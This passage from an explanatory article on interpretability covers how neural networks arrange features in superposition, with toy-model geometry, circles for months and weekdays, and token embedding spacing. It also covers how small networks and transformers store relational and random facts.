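Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature at right angles to all others has Dᵢ = 1, which means it has a dimension to itself. In networks trained with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the values of Dᵢ clustered at a few fractions. Each fraction corresponded to a regular shape, and the networks contained many copies of these shapes in separate subspaces.

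| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Dᵢ | Cosines between features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | −1 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | −0.5 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | −0.33 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | 0.31 and −0.81 |

The networks arranged features in opposite pairs over a wide range of sparsities. This may be because m dimensions can hold at most 2m directions with no positive cosine between any two, and opposite pairs reach that limit. With more than 2m features, some must interfere in a way that the ReLU can't remove by itself.

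The fractions generally add up to about the number of dimensions, and *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) describes training as dividing a fixed total capacity among the features. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) checked this in 3,200 training runs with 1,024 features and between 16 and 512 dimensions, and found that the networks used nearly all their capacity throughout. They also proved that if the fractions add up to exactly the number of dimensions, the features must form groups in perpendicular subspaces, so that features interfere only within their own group. When features were very rare, the networks fell slightly short of full capacity and some features spread across several groups. Ivanov and colleagues verified full capacity only in toy models.

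The regular shapes also depend on the features being alike. Elhage and colleagues started with five features arranged in a pentagon, each present 5% of the time, and made one of them rarer. The other four directions moved towards it. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the best arrangement became two pairs of opposite directions, with the rare feature left out. Training often got stuck in the worse of the two arrangements, so they trained each network several times and kept the best result. Features in language models differ greatly in frequency and importance, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of the geometry in these small networks carries over to larger models.

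Interference also makes a network easier to fool. If many other features each add a little to the reading for feature 1, an attacker can change all of them slightly and alter that reading a lot. As superposition increased, the toy networks became more than three times as vulnerable to such attacks. Elhage and colleagues hesitate to say how much this explains the vulnerability of real networks, for which there are other theories.

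### Sharing a neuron when there is room to spare

The hidden list h in these networks has no preferred axes. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer, so that h = ReLU(Wx), and trained networks with ten features and five neurons. When each feature was present at least half the time, every neuron represented one feature. When features were present 5% to 8% of the time, the best network stored eight features and every neuron responded to several. When they were present 4% of the time or less, the best network represented each of the ten features with a pair of neurons. Five neurons form ten pairs, so if no two features used the same pair, each neuron helped represent four features.

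These neurons are polysemantic because the network has fewer neurons than features. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024), Lecomte and colleagues describe what they call incidental polysemanticity, which has a different cause. Before training, a network's weights are random, and by chance two features may both be most strongly connected to the same neuron. Training can then strengthen both connections, even if other neurons are free.

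Some features are likely to start out on the same neuron even when neurons far outnumber features. If each of 100 features begins with its strongest connection to a random one of 1,000 neurons, each of the 4,950 pairs of features has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing a neuron, so about five pairs would be expected to share one. According to *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), Lecomte and colleagues proved that a constant fraction of these collisions produces polysemantic neurons.

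The two-feature example helps explain why a collision can survive training. If two features have opposite signs on one neuron and never occur together, the readings are always correct and the loss doesn't penalise the overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, adds that noise or a training penalty that favours sparse activity can help preserve the overlap. If the features sometimes occur together, each co-occurrence causes an error that a spare neuron could prevent, so incidental sharing should be less common among such features.

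The survey also points out that a list of what a neuron responds to doesn't show how many features there are or the angles between them. To demonstrate superposition in the strict sense, researchers have to recover more features from the vector than it has dimensions. They can do this directly in a toy network because they know the input features.

The effect of enlarging the network depends on the cause. More dimensions reduce the need for features to share them, but chance collisions become rarer only in proportion to the number of neurons. In the example with 100 features, a network with 10,000 neurons would still have a roughly even chance of a collision.

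### Features that occur together

So far we have assumed that the features are independent. More generally, if q is the probability that both features are on, the loss from sharing one dimension with opposite signs is 2q, whatever the individual probabilities. The loss is zero if the features never occur together, but if they always do, q = p and sharing fails whenever either is on.

Perfectly correlated on/off features can instead share a dimension with the same sign. If both have weight 1/√2, then h = √2 when both are on, and each reading is √2 × 1/√2 = 1. When both are off, h and both readings are zero. One dimension therefore stores both features without error, and no ReLU is needed. The two directions overlap completely, and the interference helps because each feature supplies half of its own reading and half of the other's.

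Elhage and colleagues also trained toy networks on correlated features, but these networks could gain less from such sharing. The correlated features were always present or absent together, but their strengths were independent, so a single number could store the average of two strengths and lose the difference between them. The networks put correlated features at right angles when there was enough room and side by side when there wasn't. When room was tighter still, they merged each pair into a single direction for the sum. They placed features that never occurred together in opposite directions.

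Real text has much richer correlations than pairs. To study them while still knowing every feature, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, introduced Bag-of-Words Superposition. They took WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and kept the 10,000 most frequent words after removing common ones such as prepositions. Each input covers 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs and has one entry per word, which is 1 if the word appears and 0 if it doesn't. They used about 1.6 million inputs for training and 180,000 for checking the results. The network is the one Elhage and colleagues used, with words in place of the artificial features.

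### Why "December" helps to reconstruct "Christmas"

The reading for word i separates into three parts:

x′ᵢ = ReLU(|Wᵢ|²xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ).

The word's own contribution is the signal, the sum over other words is the interference, and bᵢ is a constant. If words occurred independently, the interference would be noise, and the network would have to remove it. But in real text, the presence of one word is evidence about which others are present. A passage that contains "December" is more likely than average to contain "Christmas", so if their directions have a positive dot product, "December" correctly raises the reading for "Christmas". Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference.

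"Christmas" by itself gets a reading of only about 0.2, although the correct value is 1. As an invented example, suppose "Christmas" contributes 0.5 and the constant is −0.3. If "December" and "Day" together add 0.3, the reading rises to 0.5 when all three words are present. When "December" and "Day" appear without "Christmas", the reading is 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, which is correct. The trained network uses the same combination of supporting words, a negative constant and a ReLU. The drawback is that "Christmas" gets a low reading when it appears in an unusual context.

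Prieto and colleagues found that interference improved the reading in 81% of the passages that contained "Christmas". The effect was stronger for rarer words. The network could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" or the band members' surnames one at a time, but in real passages its output explained more than half of the variance in whether they appeared. For "mbar", a unit of air pressure, other weather words improved the reading in every passage.

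These results mean that a word's reading may be correct even if the network has stored little about that word separately. If we edited the vector to remove "December", the reading for "Christmas" would also fall, even though we hadn't changed the direction for "Christmas". Unlike the side effects in the pentagon, this one comes from how people write. Training on the same text again should reproduce it, whereas independent features of equal importance could take any positions around a pentagon.

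### Why compression favours overlap between related words

One reason for a network to use correlations is that the total squared length of its feature directions can then be smaller. If it stores features separately and filters out the interference, each represented feature needs a direction of length about 1, so the squared lengths add up to about n, the number of features. A network that relies on correlations can instead project the input onto the top m principal components, which are the m combinations of features that vary most. WᵀW is then a projection matrix, and the squared lengths add up to exactly m.

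In the two-feature example, the weights +1 and −1 have a total squared length of 2, and the weights 1/√2 and 1/√2 have a total of 1. With 10,000 words and 200 dimensions, the totals would be 10,000 and 200, so the average word in the second solution would have a squared length of 0.02. Many networks, including most language models, are trained with weight decay, a penalty on the total squared size of the weights, which favours the solution that uses correlations, especially when m is much smaller than n.

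This solution is accurate only if a few combinations of words account for most of the variation, because the network loses everything else. Prieto and colleagues argue that when these combinations account for only part of the variation, the network can use correlated words to reinforce each other and still use the ReLU to remove the remaining errors.

The experimental results are consistent with this account. With 200 dimensions, the learned directions formed clusters of related words, such as sports terms or proper names. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but reappeared when the researchers added weight decay. How words could be recovered also depended on their frequency. In a network with 800 dimensions, a purely linear readout recovered the 522 most frequent words reasonably well, but another 4,073 needed a nonlinear one.

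Clusters can look meaningful even when the network barely represents the individual words. Prieto and colleagues looked separately at words for which the network explained less than 30% of the variance, and these also grouped by meaning. A rare astronomy word may end up near other astronomy words because the network has stored the general topic and little else. So sensible nearest neighbours show what a word tends to occur with, but not that the word itself can be recovered from its vector.

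### A circle of months

Correlations can also produce more specific shapes. In WikiText-103, "January" appears with "February" and "December" more often than with "August", and the other months also appear more often with their neighbors in the calendar than with distant months. Prieto and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, to the entries for the twelve months in the raw data. The months formed a circle in calendar order. The directions learned by a network with 1,000 dimensions formed the same circle.

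If the correlation between two months depends only on the number of steps between them around the calendar, the principal components are waves. Apart from a component with the same value for every month, the largest are usually the slowest waves, cos(30°k) and sin(30°k), where k numbers the months from 0 to 11. With these two waves as coordinates, the months lie at equal steps around a circle. The cosine similarity is 0.87 for neighbouring months, 0 for months three steps apart, and −1 for opposite months.

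The directions for "Christmas" and "summer" are similar to those of the months they usually accompany, so "December" adds to the reading for "Christmas" and "June" subtracts from it. If a passage mentions every month, the contributions almost cancel. This is correct, because a list of all twelve months is little evidence for or against Christmas.

The network stops arranging features in a circle when it has enough dimensions. Prieto and colleagues showed this with twelve artificial features whose correlations followed the same cycle. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged them in a circle. With six to ten, it used opposite pairs, as in Elhage and colleagues' networks, and with twelve it put every feature at right angles to the others. In the Wikipedia experiment, the months moved towards right angles at a size where the rarer Roman numerals were still arranged in order.

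No part of this network does calendar arithmetic, so a circle can form just because it compresses the data well. A linear readout also recovered the individual months, explaining 98% of the variance. Prieto and colleagues conclude that a circle doesn't by itself contradict the idea that each feature has one direction, because twelve such directions can form a circle.

### Circles that language models use

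In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for features that need more than one dimension. They grouped similar directions learned by sparse autoencoders and looked at the part of the model's vectors that each group could reconstruct. The results included circles for the days of the week and the months of the year.

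Researchers tested whether models use the circles by giving Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B problems such as which day comes two days after Monday. A circle suits this task because the days repeat. If each day is a step of about 51 degrees, adding two days means turning by about 103 degrees, and the same turn takes Saturday to Monday. If the days were on a straight line from Monday to Sunday, the model would need a separate rule for going past Sunday.

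Engels and colleagues then moved the model's internal vector along the circle, and the answer changed as they predicted. This suggests that the circle affects the calculation and doesn't only reflect which words occur together. The experiment doesn't show how the circle arose, however. Correlations in text may have produced it first, and the model may then have come to use it for arithmetic.

Prieto and colleagues give examples of circles and maps that correlation can't explain. They trained a small network to add whole numbers modulo 113, so that 112 + 1 gives 0. Each pair of numbers appeared only once, so no number occurred more often with one partner than with another, but the network still developed circles. The coordinates on these circles are sines and cosines that the network needs for the calculation. Accuracy was 94% when the researchers kept only those components of the embeddings,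 and it fell from 100% to 3% when they removed only those components.

They repeated the test with a network that judged the relative position of 1,000 American cities. Its embeddings contained a map from which a linear readout could predict the coordinates of cities it hadn't been trained on. The network's accuracy was 98% with the full embeddings, 93% with only the map, and 22% with the map removed.

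Prieto and colleagues call such features value-coding, because the position along a direction gives a quantity such as latitude. Presence-coding features, such as the word features, only indicate whether something is there. The distinction matters for steering, because doubling the strength of "Christmas" strengthens the evidence for that word, but doubling a cosine of 0.8 gives 1.6, which isn't the cosine of any angle. To change a day on a circle, one should rotate the vector and keep its distance from the centre the same.

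In a language model, the days of the week could be both kinds at once, because they occur in patterned combinations in text and people also ask questions that need calendar arithmetic. Researchers still debate the shape. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) revisits the weekday circle with steering experiments in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL.

Ivanov and colleagues draw a related distinction between features that share dimensions to save space and features that share them because of how they relate to each other. Researchers would like to separate the first kind to get cleaner features. But completely separating the features for the days of the week would discard their order, which the model may need.

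### The spacing of token embeddings

The toy experiments depend on knowing every feature direction. In a language model, token embeddings are the easiest vectors to inspect. In June 2026, Guha compared all pairs of token embeddings in 45 open models to estimate how much unrelated directions can overlap in each model. His estimate, ε, is the average cosine plus two standard deviations. Pairs above this level should mostly be related tokens, such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats".

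In 31 of the models, ε was between 0.04 and 0.10, and in the other 14 it was above 0.20. The token embeddings are therefore nearly perpendicular in most of the larger models.

Random vectors in 4,096 dimensions typically have cosines around 1/64 and would have an ε of about 0.03. Llama 2 7B has an ε of 0.065, about twice as large. Guha notes that the embeddings start out random and that training mostly preserves their spacing. Near-perpendicular embeddings therefore don't show that training arranged them to avoid interference, as it did in the toy networks.

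Guha also found that ε tends to be smaller in models with more dimensions, and suggests that large models may give up some capacity in exchange for more reliable readings. Random vectors would also show part of this trend, because the cosines between them shrink in proportion to 1/√d. At 16,384 dimensions, the value for random vectors is about 0.016, half the value at 4,096.

The group with high ε is also hard to interpret. Nearly all of these models use the same matrix for embeddings and unembeddings, so each vector serves as both an input and a target for prediction. Guha finds exceptions in both directions, and the cause is unknown. The average cosine in this group is often far above zero, possibly because all the embeddings share a component, much as outlier coordinates inflate cosines in the residual stream. Subtracting the average embedding before measuring the cosines would test this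 explanation.

Even perfect measurements of the angles between token embeddings would not determine the angles between features. A token embedding is a mixture of features, such as "animal", "noun" and "plural". Let a and b be feature directions of length 1, and suppose one token has the vector a + b and another has a − b. Their dot product is |a|² − |b|² = 0, so the tokens are perpendicular whatever the angle between a and b, even if the features have a cosine of 0.9. Conversely, suppose two tokens each consist of 20 features of equal strength and have ten in common. If all 30 distinct features are perpendicular to one another, the tokens still have a cosine of 0.5.

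Tokens and features also interfere in different ways. Each position in the text has exactly one token, so the model never has to read two token embeddings from the same vector at lookup. In the toy model's terms, tokens are features that never occur together. But features such as "French", "plural" and "about money" can all be present at the same position, and later layers add many more.

Guha extends the measurement to features because every layer reads the residual stream through dot products, so any direction a layer uses is subject to the same geometry. This supports a limit on how many directions a model can distinguish, but not the claim that features have the same spacing as tokens. His own results are a reason for caution, because in models with separate embedding and unembedding matrices, a token's two vectors are nearly perpendicular, and the two sets of vectors have different distributions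 of cosines. Guha calls the extension to features a hypothesis and proposes measuring the vectors in the middle layers directly. That test would still need a way to pick out the feature directions, because those vectors are also mixtures.

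## Small networks trained on relations: family trees and random facts

Small networks can also learn relations by taking a subject and a relation, such as "Colin" and "father", and producing the object, "James". Researchers can choose facts that depend on a few shared properties, as kinship does, or random facts that have nothing in common. This choice strongly affects how many dimensions the relations share.

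### Two families of the same shape

In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) trained a network on two family trees, one English and one Italian, each with twelve people in three generations. The trees have the same shape, so every English person has an Italian counterpart. For example, Colin corresponds to Alfonso, and Colin's father James corresponds to Alfonso's father Marco.

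Hinton used twelve relations:

| Generation of the answer | Male answer | Female answer |
|---|---|---|
| One up | father, uncle | mother, aunt |
| The same | husband, brother | wife, sister |
| One down | son, nephew | daughter, niece |

Combining these with the people gives 104 questions that have an answer. A few have two answers. For instance, Colin has two aunts, and the network has to output both.

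The input has 24 units for people and 12 for relations. One unit in each set is on, identifying a person and a relation, so all people are equally similar in the input. The 24 person units feed into a group of six units, and the 12 relation units feed into a separate group of six. Both groups feed into 12 units in the middle of the network. Those feed into another six, which feed into 24 output units, one for each person. Every unit after the input adds up its weighted inputs and squashes the total into a number between 0 and 1.

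The six units for the person work like a token embedding with six coordinates. Hinton trained all the weights by gradient descent on 100 of the 104 questions, going through the set 1,500 times. By then, the output units for correct answers were always above 0.8 and the others below 0.2.

### What the six units represent

Hinton interpreted three of the six units by looking at their weights. One mainly separated the English people from the Italians. Another represented generation, with an intermediate value for the middle generation. A third represented which branch of the family a person belonged to. The input didn't include any of these properties.

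These features are useful because many answers depend on them. Suppose the question is who Arthur's father is. Arthur is English, which leaves 12 of the 24 people. He belongs to the middle generation and "father" means one generation up, which leaves the four oldest: Christopher, Penelope, Andrew and Christine. Only Christopher and Andrew are male, and of those two, only Christopher is in Arthur's branch of the family.

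A person's generation helps answer every question, because each relation either keeps the generation the same or changes it by one. The network can learn this rule once and use it for many facts. Hinton calls such rules micro-inferences. His example is a unit that turns on when the person is old and the relation requires two people of the same age, as "husband" does in these families. This unit can support all the old people as possible answers.

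A code with arbitrary labels couldn't use rules like this. Six on/off units have 64 possible patterns, enough to give each of 24 people a different one. But the patterns for two old people might have nothing in common, as in the most compact code for Olah's coloured shapes. The network would then have to learn separately what being old implies for each of them.

None of the six units represented the person's sex. Each relation already determines the sex of the answer, and one of the six relation units encoded only that. The network could have given Christopher and Penelope identical vectors and still answered every question correctly, because they have the same children and only one of them has a wife. Hinton thought that a relation such as "spouse" would have made the network more likely to represent sex. A property that seems obvious to people may therefore have no dimension if the training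 questions don't require it.

Interpreting single units in this network makes sense because each applies its own nonlinear function, which gives the layer a privileged basis. Hinton also shrank all the weights by 0.2% after every update so that only useful weights would stay large, which made the weights easier to interpret. But this shrinking acts as a penalty on the squares of the weights. The penalty on two weights of w/2 is (w/2)² + (w/2)² = w²/2, half the penalty on one weight of w, so two units sometimes shared a role that one could have filled.

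### How one family helps with the other

Most units ignored nationality, so English people had vectors very similar to those of their Italian counterparts. Weights that help find Arthur's father therefore also help find the father of Emilio, Arthur's counterpart.

Hinton trained the network twice, starting from different random weights, and tested it each time on the four questions he had left out of training. It answered all four correctly in one run and three in the other. Simple associations between people would have given the wrong answers, because the person in each test question had occurred with other people during training but never with the right answer.

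Eight test answers are very few, and the network had already learned 96% of the facts. Later experiments on the same task showed that this kind of network generalises badly when many more facts are missing.

Sharing also caused interference. In all four test questions from the run that Hinton illustrates, the output unit for the correct person's counterpart in the other family was slightly active. An English person and their counterpart differ in little besides nationality, so the counterpart is always close to the correct answer.

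### Why networks learn shared structure first

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) explains why networks learn shared properties early in training. It analyses a network with two weight matrices and no nonlinear functions, which predicts the properties of an item x as W₂W₁x. This network is simple enough that exact formulas can describe its whole course of training.

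The four items in their example are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The table below slightly extends their list of properties to make the arithmetic easier.

| Item | Grows | Moves | Has roots | Flies | Swims | Has bark | Has petals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Salmon | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Oak | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rose | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

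Singular value decomposition splits this table into a sum of four patterns. Each pattern links a contrast between items to a set of properties, and its singular value s measures its strength. The contrast between animals and plants is stronger than the one between the canary and the salmon because it involves all four items and every property except "grows", while the other involves only two items and two properties.

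Let a be the strength with which the network has learned a pattern so far. With a suitable unit of time, the solution that Saxe and colleagues derive means that a grows at the rate

2a(s − a).

The factor a appears because the prediction depends on the product of two matrices, and a change in one has little effect while the other is small. At first, a grows exponentially at a rate of about 2s, so stronger patterns soon pull ahead. If a starts at 0.001, the patterns reach half their final strength at these times:

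| Pattern | Singular value | Two matrices | One matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| All living things | 2.65 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Animal or plant | 1.73 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| Bird or fish | 1.00 | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| Tree or flower | 1.00 | 3.5 | 0.7 |

In a network with a single matrix, each pattern's strength a grows at the rate s − a, so all patterns reach half their final strength at the same time. The tendency to learn broad distinctions first therefore comes from having at least two layers.

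The order of learning also causes temporary mistakes. After training, the prediction for whether a salmon flies is the sum of 0.25 from "all living things", 0.25 from "animal or plant" and −0.5 from "bird or fish", which is correctly 0. But midway through training, when the network has learned the first two patterns and little of the third, the prediction rises to almost 0.4. Saxe and colleagues compare such errors to children's temporary false beliefs, for example that worms have bones.

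A category must also be large or distinct enough for the network to learn it at all. Saxe and colleagues studied categories hidden among irrelevant items and properties, and found that the network learns a category only if

(p − q)² / (q(1 − q)) × KₒKf / √(NₒNf) > 1.

Here p is the probability that a member has one of the category's properties, q is the probability of a property elsewhere, Kₒ and Kf are the numbers of items and properties in the category, and Nₒ and Nf are the total numbers of items and properties. With 1,000 items, 1,600 properties, p = 0.6 and q = 0.2, a category of 40 items and 40 properties scores 1.26, so the network learns it. A category of 30 items and 30 properties scores 0.71, and the network doesn't learn it at all.

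After training, a single direction in the hidden layer separates animals from plants and contributes to the predictions for six properties. Training determines the hidden vectors only up to a rotation, so this direction doesn't have to match any single unit, whereas "generation" did match one in Hinton's nonlinear network.

The theory doesn't fully explain the family-tree results. It depends only on correlations between inputs and outputs, and in Hinton's test questions the correlations between people counted against the right answers. His network needed nonlinear units to combine a person with a relation. But Saxe and colleagues found that the course of learning in their solution closely resembles that of an earlier nonlinear network trained on animals and plants, so the tendency to learn broad structure doesn't seem to depend on linearity.

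### Storing random facts in the weights

Random facts have no broad structure to learn first, and knowing one doesn't help with any other. If we pair 4,096 subjects with 4,096 attributes at random, a table of this relation has a single 1 in each row and column, and all its singular values are equal.

One account of how transformers memorise such facts is that they store them in their weight matrices. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, analysed this for subject vectors e and answer vectors u that are random and stay fixed during training. For a single relation that pairs each subject x with its own answer f(x), one matrix can store all the pairs:

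W = Σ u_f(x) e_xᵀ.

Multiplying W by the vector of one subject gives that subject's answer, plus a small amount of every other answer:

We_x = u_f(x) + (the sum over all other subjects x′ of (e_x′ · e_x) u_f(x′)).

The added terms are interference. If all vectors have length 1, each term changes the score of a wrong answer by roughly 1/d, with a random sign, and N of them add up to roughly √N/d. With 10,000 pairs and 1,000 dimensions, the interference is about 0.1, while the right answer scores about 1. The matrix can therefore store ten times as many pairs as there are dimensions. If the subject vectors had to be perpendicular, there could be only d of them. Nichani and colleagues prove that the capacity grows in proportion to d², the number of entries in the matrix, apart from logarithmic factors.

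For several relations, they prove that a one-layer transformer can recall every fact if either its attention matrices or its MLP has roughly as many parameters as there are facts, again up to logarithmic factors. In this account, the subject's vector identifies the subject but contains no information about the subject's attributes.

Nichani and colleagues assume that no two relations share an answer, just as no president is also a capital. This gives even random facts some shared structure, because every "capital" question has a capital as its answer. They prove that a simplified model goes through a stage of training, which they call hallucination, when its output depends only on the relation. Given a question about the capital of France, the model at this stage spreads its prediction over all the capitals.

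### Storing the answers in the subject's vector

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, analysed networks that can also learn the subject vectors. In their task, each of R relations is a separate random pairing of N subjects with the same N attributes, so an attribute can be the answer for several relations.

In this setting, the subject's vector can contain the answers. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a transformer with one layer can recall all the facts with

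d = 6R log₂N + 1

coordinates. Each attribute has a code of 6 log₂N entries, all either 1 or −1, and a subject's vector lists the codes of its R attributes one after another. For 4,096 subjects, log₂N is 12, so a code has 72 entries. With 16 relations, the vector needs 16 × 72 + 1 = 1,153 coordinates. The logarithm has base 2. With the natural logarithm, the formula would give about 800.

The codes must be different enough for the network to tell them apart. The dot product of a 72-entry code with itself is 72. Ravfogel and colleagues show that there is a set of 4,096 such codes in which any two have a dot product of at most 54, so the right attribute always gets the highest score.

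The last coordinate is 0 for subjects and holds the number j for relation j. Attention adds the subject's vector to the relation's vector, and a small MLP then selects the right block of the result. For the code v in block ℓ, it computes

ReLU(v − 2|j − ℓ|) − ReLU(−v − 2|j − ℓ|)

for every entry and adds up the blocks. In the block that the question asks about, ℓ = j, so the expression is ReLU(v) − ReLU(−v), which is just v. In every other block, the MLP subtracts at least 2 from numbers that are at most 1, and ReLU turns the negative results into 0.

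As an example with shorter codes, suppose a subject's birthplace has the code (1, −1) in block 1 and the subject's occupation has the code (−1, −1) in block 2. For a question about occupation, j = 2. Block 1 becomes ReLU(−1, −3) − ReLU(−3, −1) = (0, 0), and block 2 becomes ReLU(−1, −1) − ReLU(1, 1) = (−1, −1). Their sum is (−1, −1), the code for the occupation.

The logarithm in the formula applies only to the length of one vector. The whole table of subject vectors has 4,096 × 1,153 numbers, or about 4.7 million, for 65,536 facts. Ravfogel and colleagues say the total number of parameters is similar to that in Nichani and colleagues' account. The construction stores the facts in the embedding table instead of the matrices, and the model can look up one row of the table at a time.

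### What another relation costs

In the proof, all the relations share one vector, but each has its own block of coordinates, so a seventeenth relation would need 72 more coordinates. In Hinton's families, by contrast, adding "grandfather" would require no new property of the person, because it means a male relative two generations up. A single dimension for generation can serve many relations because their answers all depend on the person's generation. A random birthplace gives no information about a random occupation, so the vector has to store both.

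This difference might not be visible in single coordinates, because a rotation would spread the codes of all 16 relations over every coordinate while keeping their subspaces separate and perpendicular. To find out whether relations really share dimensions, one has to compare those subspaces.

The number of dimensions grows in proportion to R because the relations share their answers. In the setting of Nichani and colleagues, where relations don't share answers, Ravfogel and colleagues need only 6 log₂(NR) coordinates, or 96 in the example. The subject's vector contains a code for the subject, the relation's vector contains a code for the relation, and the answer's vector is the sum of those two vectors. This works because each of the 65,536 answers belongs to only one question, so its vector can contain that question's codes. If "London" is the answer to many questions, its single vector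 can't match the sums for all of them.

Chains of relations also require more capacity when facts are random. In a family tree, "father's father" is two steps up, but 16 random relations produce 16² = 256 unrelated two-step questions about each subject and 65,536 four-step questions. A network that answers in a single pass must either store all these answers in the subject's vector or use an MLP wide enough to look up each intermediate answer.

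Ravfogel and colleagues show that a model avoids this problem if it writes down the intermediate answers, because it can then look up a new vector after each step. They tested this with 2,048 subjects, 16 relations and 256 coordinates. Networks that wrote down the steps answered four-step questions almost perfectly, while accuracy fell sharply for networks that didn't.

### What trained networks do

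A proof that a solution exists doesn't show that training finds it, so Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on 4,096 subjects and between 2 and 16 relations. With 128 coordinates, the networks learned all the facts, even for 16 relations. The proof's 1,153 coordinates are far more than necessary, partly because a trained coordinate can take many values, not only 1 and −1.

When the subject vectors stayed fixed at random values, as in the analysis by Nichani and colleagues, 16 relations required 512 coordinates. The gap between fixed and learned vectors widens as the number of subjects grows. Ravfogel and colleagues searched for the smallest vector that gave 95% accuracy on eight relations, with 128 to 32,768 subjects. With learned vectors, each doubling of the number of subjects added roughly the same number of coordinates. With fixed vectors and an MLP of constant width,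 the number of coordinates grew in proportion to the number of subjects. When the MLP's width grew with the number of coordinates, d, then d grew in proportion to the square root of the number of subjects. This is expected if the MLP stores the facts, because its number of parameters then grows with d².

The learned subject vectors also encoded the subjects' attributes. For each relation, Ravfogel and colleagues fitted a linear map from subject vectors to attribute vectors, using some of the subjects, and tested it on the rest. The transformer had learned the facts about all the subjects, including those used only to test the map. The maps were almost perfect for networks with enough coordinates and no better than chance for networks with fixed random subject vectors.

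They then used the maps to edit facts. They changed a vector by the smallest amount that should replace the attribute for one relation, and checked the answers for all the relations. The network usually gave the new attribute for the edited relation and the old attributes for the others. So it's possible to change the attribute for one relation with little effect on the rest, even though all 16 relations share a vector.

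*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) describes networks that also tend to store facts geometrically when the facts have no statistical redundancy. They do this even when storing the facts in the weights would be just as compact and easier for training to find. The paper calls this the memorization puzzle and leaves its cause as an open question.

### Keeping the selector and replacing the facts

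If the facts are all in the subject vectors, the rest of the network should work equally well with different facts. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this by freezing a trained network and drawing new random pairings for every relation. They calculated the new subject vectors instead of training them, choosing for each subject the shortest vector from which the existing linear maps would produce the new attributes.

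The frozen network answered questions about the new facts with accuracy the paper describes as substantial, although it had never trained on them. A network that stored the old facts in its MLP should have performed at chance level, as networks trained with fixed random subject vectors did in the same test. The result is strong evidence that the MLP had learned to select an attribute by relation, as in the proof.

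### Mistakes when the vector is too short

With too few coordinates, the relations cannot have separate subspaces, and their codes interfere. The selector should then return a mixture of the subject's attributes, and the network should sometimes answer with an attribute that belongs to the right subject but the wrong relation. To check this, Ravfogel and colleagues classified the errors of networks with 4,096 subjects and 16 relations.

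| Subject vectors | Coordinates | Accuracy | Errors that name another attribute of the same subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 24 | 6% | 78% |
| Learned | 48 | 59% | 84% |
| Learned | 64 | 99% | 70% |
| Fixed | 128 | 7% | 10% |
| Fixed | 256 | 55% | 39% |

With 48 learned coordinates, the network gave the right attribute an average probability of 36% and the subject's 15 other attributes 34% in total. A wrong answer picked at random would be one of those 15 only 0.37% of the time. Networks with fixed vectors wrongly gave another of the subject's attributes less often at similar accuracy, so these errors help to show where a network stores its facts.

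The relations have nothing in common, so this interference comes purely from lack of space and almost disappears when the vector is longer. Hinton's network, by contrast, confused related answers. It partly activated an Italian in place of an English person because the two have the same position in their families.

### Preliminary results in language models

Facts in language models are more regular than random facts but less regular than two matching family trees. Ravfogel and colleagues tested five pretrained models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-14B, on 42 relations for people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages. For each relation, they fitted a linear map from the vector at the last token of the subject's name to the unembedding of the answer's first token. They then tested each map on other subjects, ranking every token in the vocabulary by how well it matched the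 map's output.

They scored each map by the average of 1/rank, which is 1 if the right token always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. At the best layer, the average over models was 0.69 for people and 0.44 for films. For people, the score was already 0.44 when the map used the token embeddings, before any layer had added information. The best layers were mostly in the second half of the network. Later layers may therefore build the kind of vector that the one-layer network has to store in its embedding table.

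The results were similar on T-REx, a dataset that matches Wikipedia text to facts in a database. In three models, the maps ranked the right token first for 53% to 55% of the facts, compared with 14% to 18% for always guessing the most common answer.

These tests show only that a linear map can extract the information. Ravfogel and colleagues edited the vectors in the small networks but not in the pretrained models, so we don't know whether the pretrained models use the same kind of selector.

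Real facts are also correlated, which makes success on new subjects harder to interpret. In Llama 3.1 8B, the map for the languages a person speaks was right 86% of the time, far more often than the average map. A person's name often suggests a country, and the country suggests a language, so this map could do well without a separate code for each person's language. Country, citizenship and language might then share dimensions, as the relations in Hinton's families do. Ravfogel and colleagues fitted the map for each relation separately, and their scores don't measure how much the maps overlap.

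## Linear decoders that work for several relations

Researchers can test whether two relations share dimensions in a language model by building a linear decoder for one relation and trying it on the other. If a decoder that maps cities to their countries also maps foods to their countries of origin, it must be using something that the vectors for cities and foods have in common.

### One affine map per relation

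A transformer applies many nonlinear layers between reading "Miles Davis plays the" and predicting "trumpet". Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether one affine map, a matrix plus a constant, can stand in for those layers when the relation is fixed:

o ≈ Ws + b.

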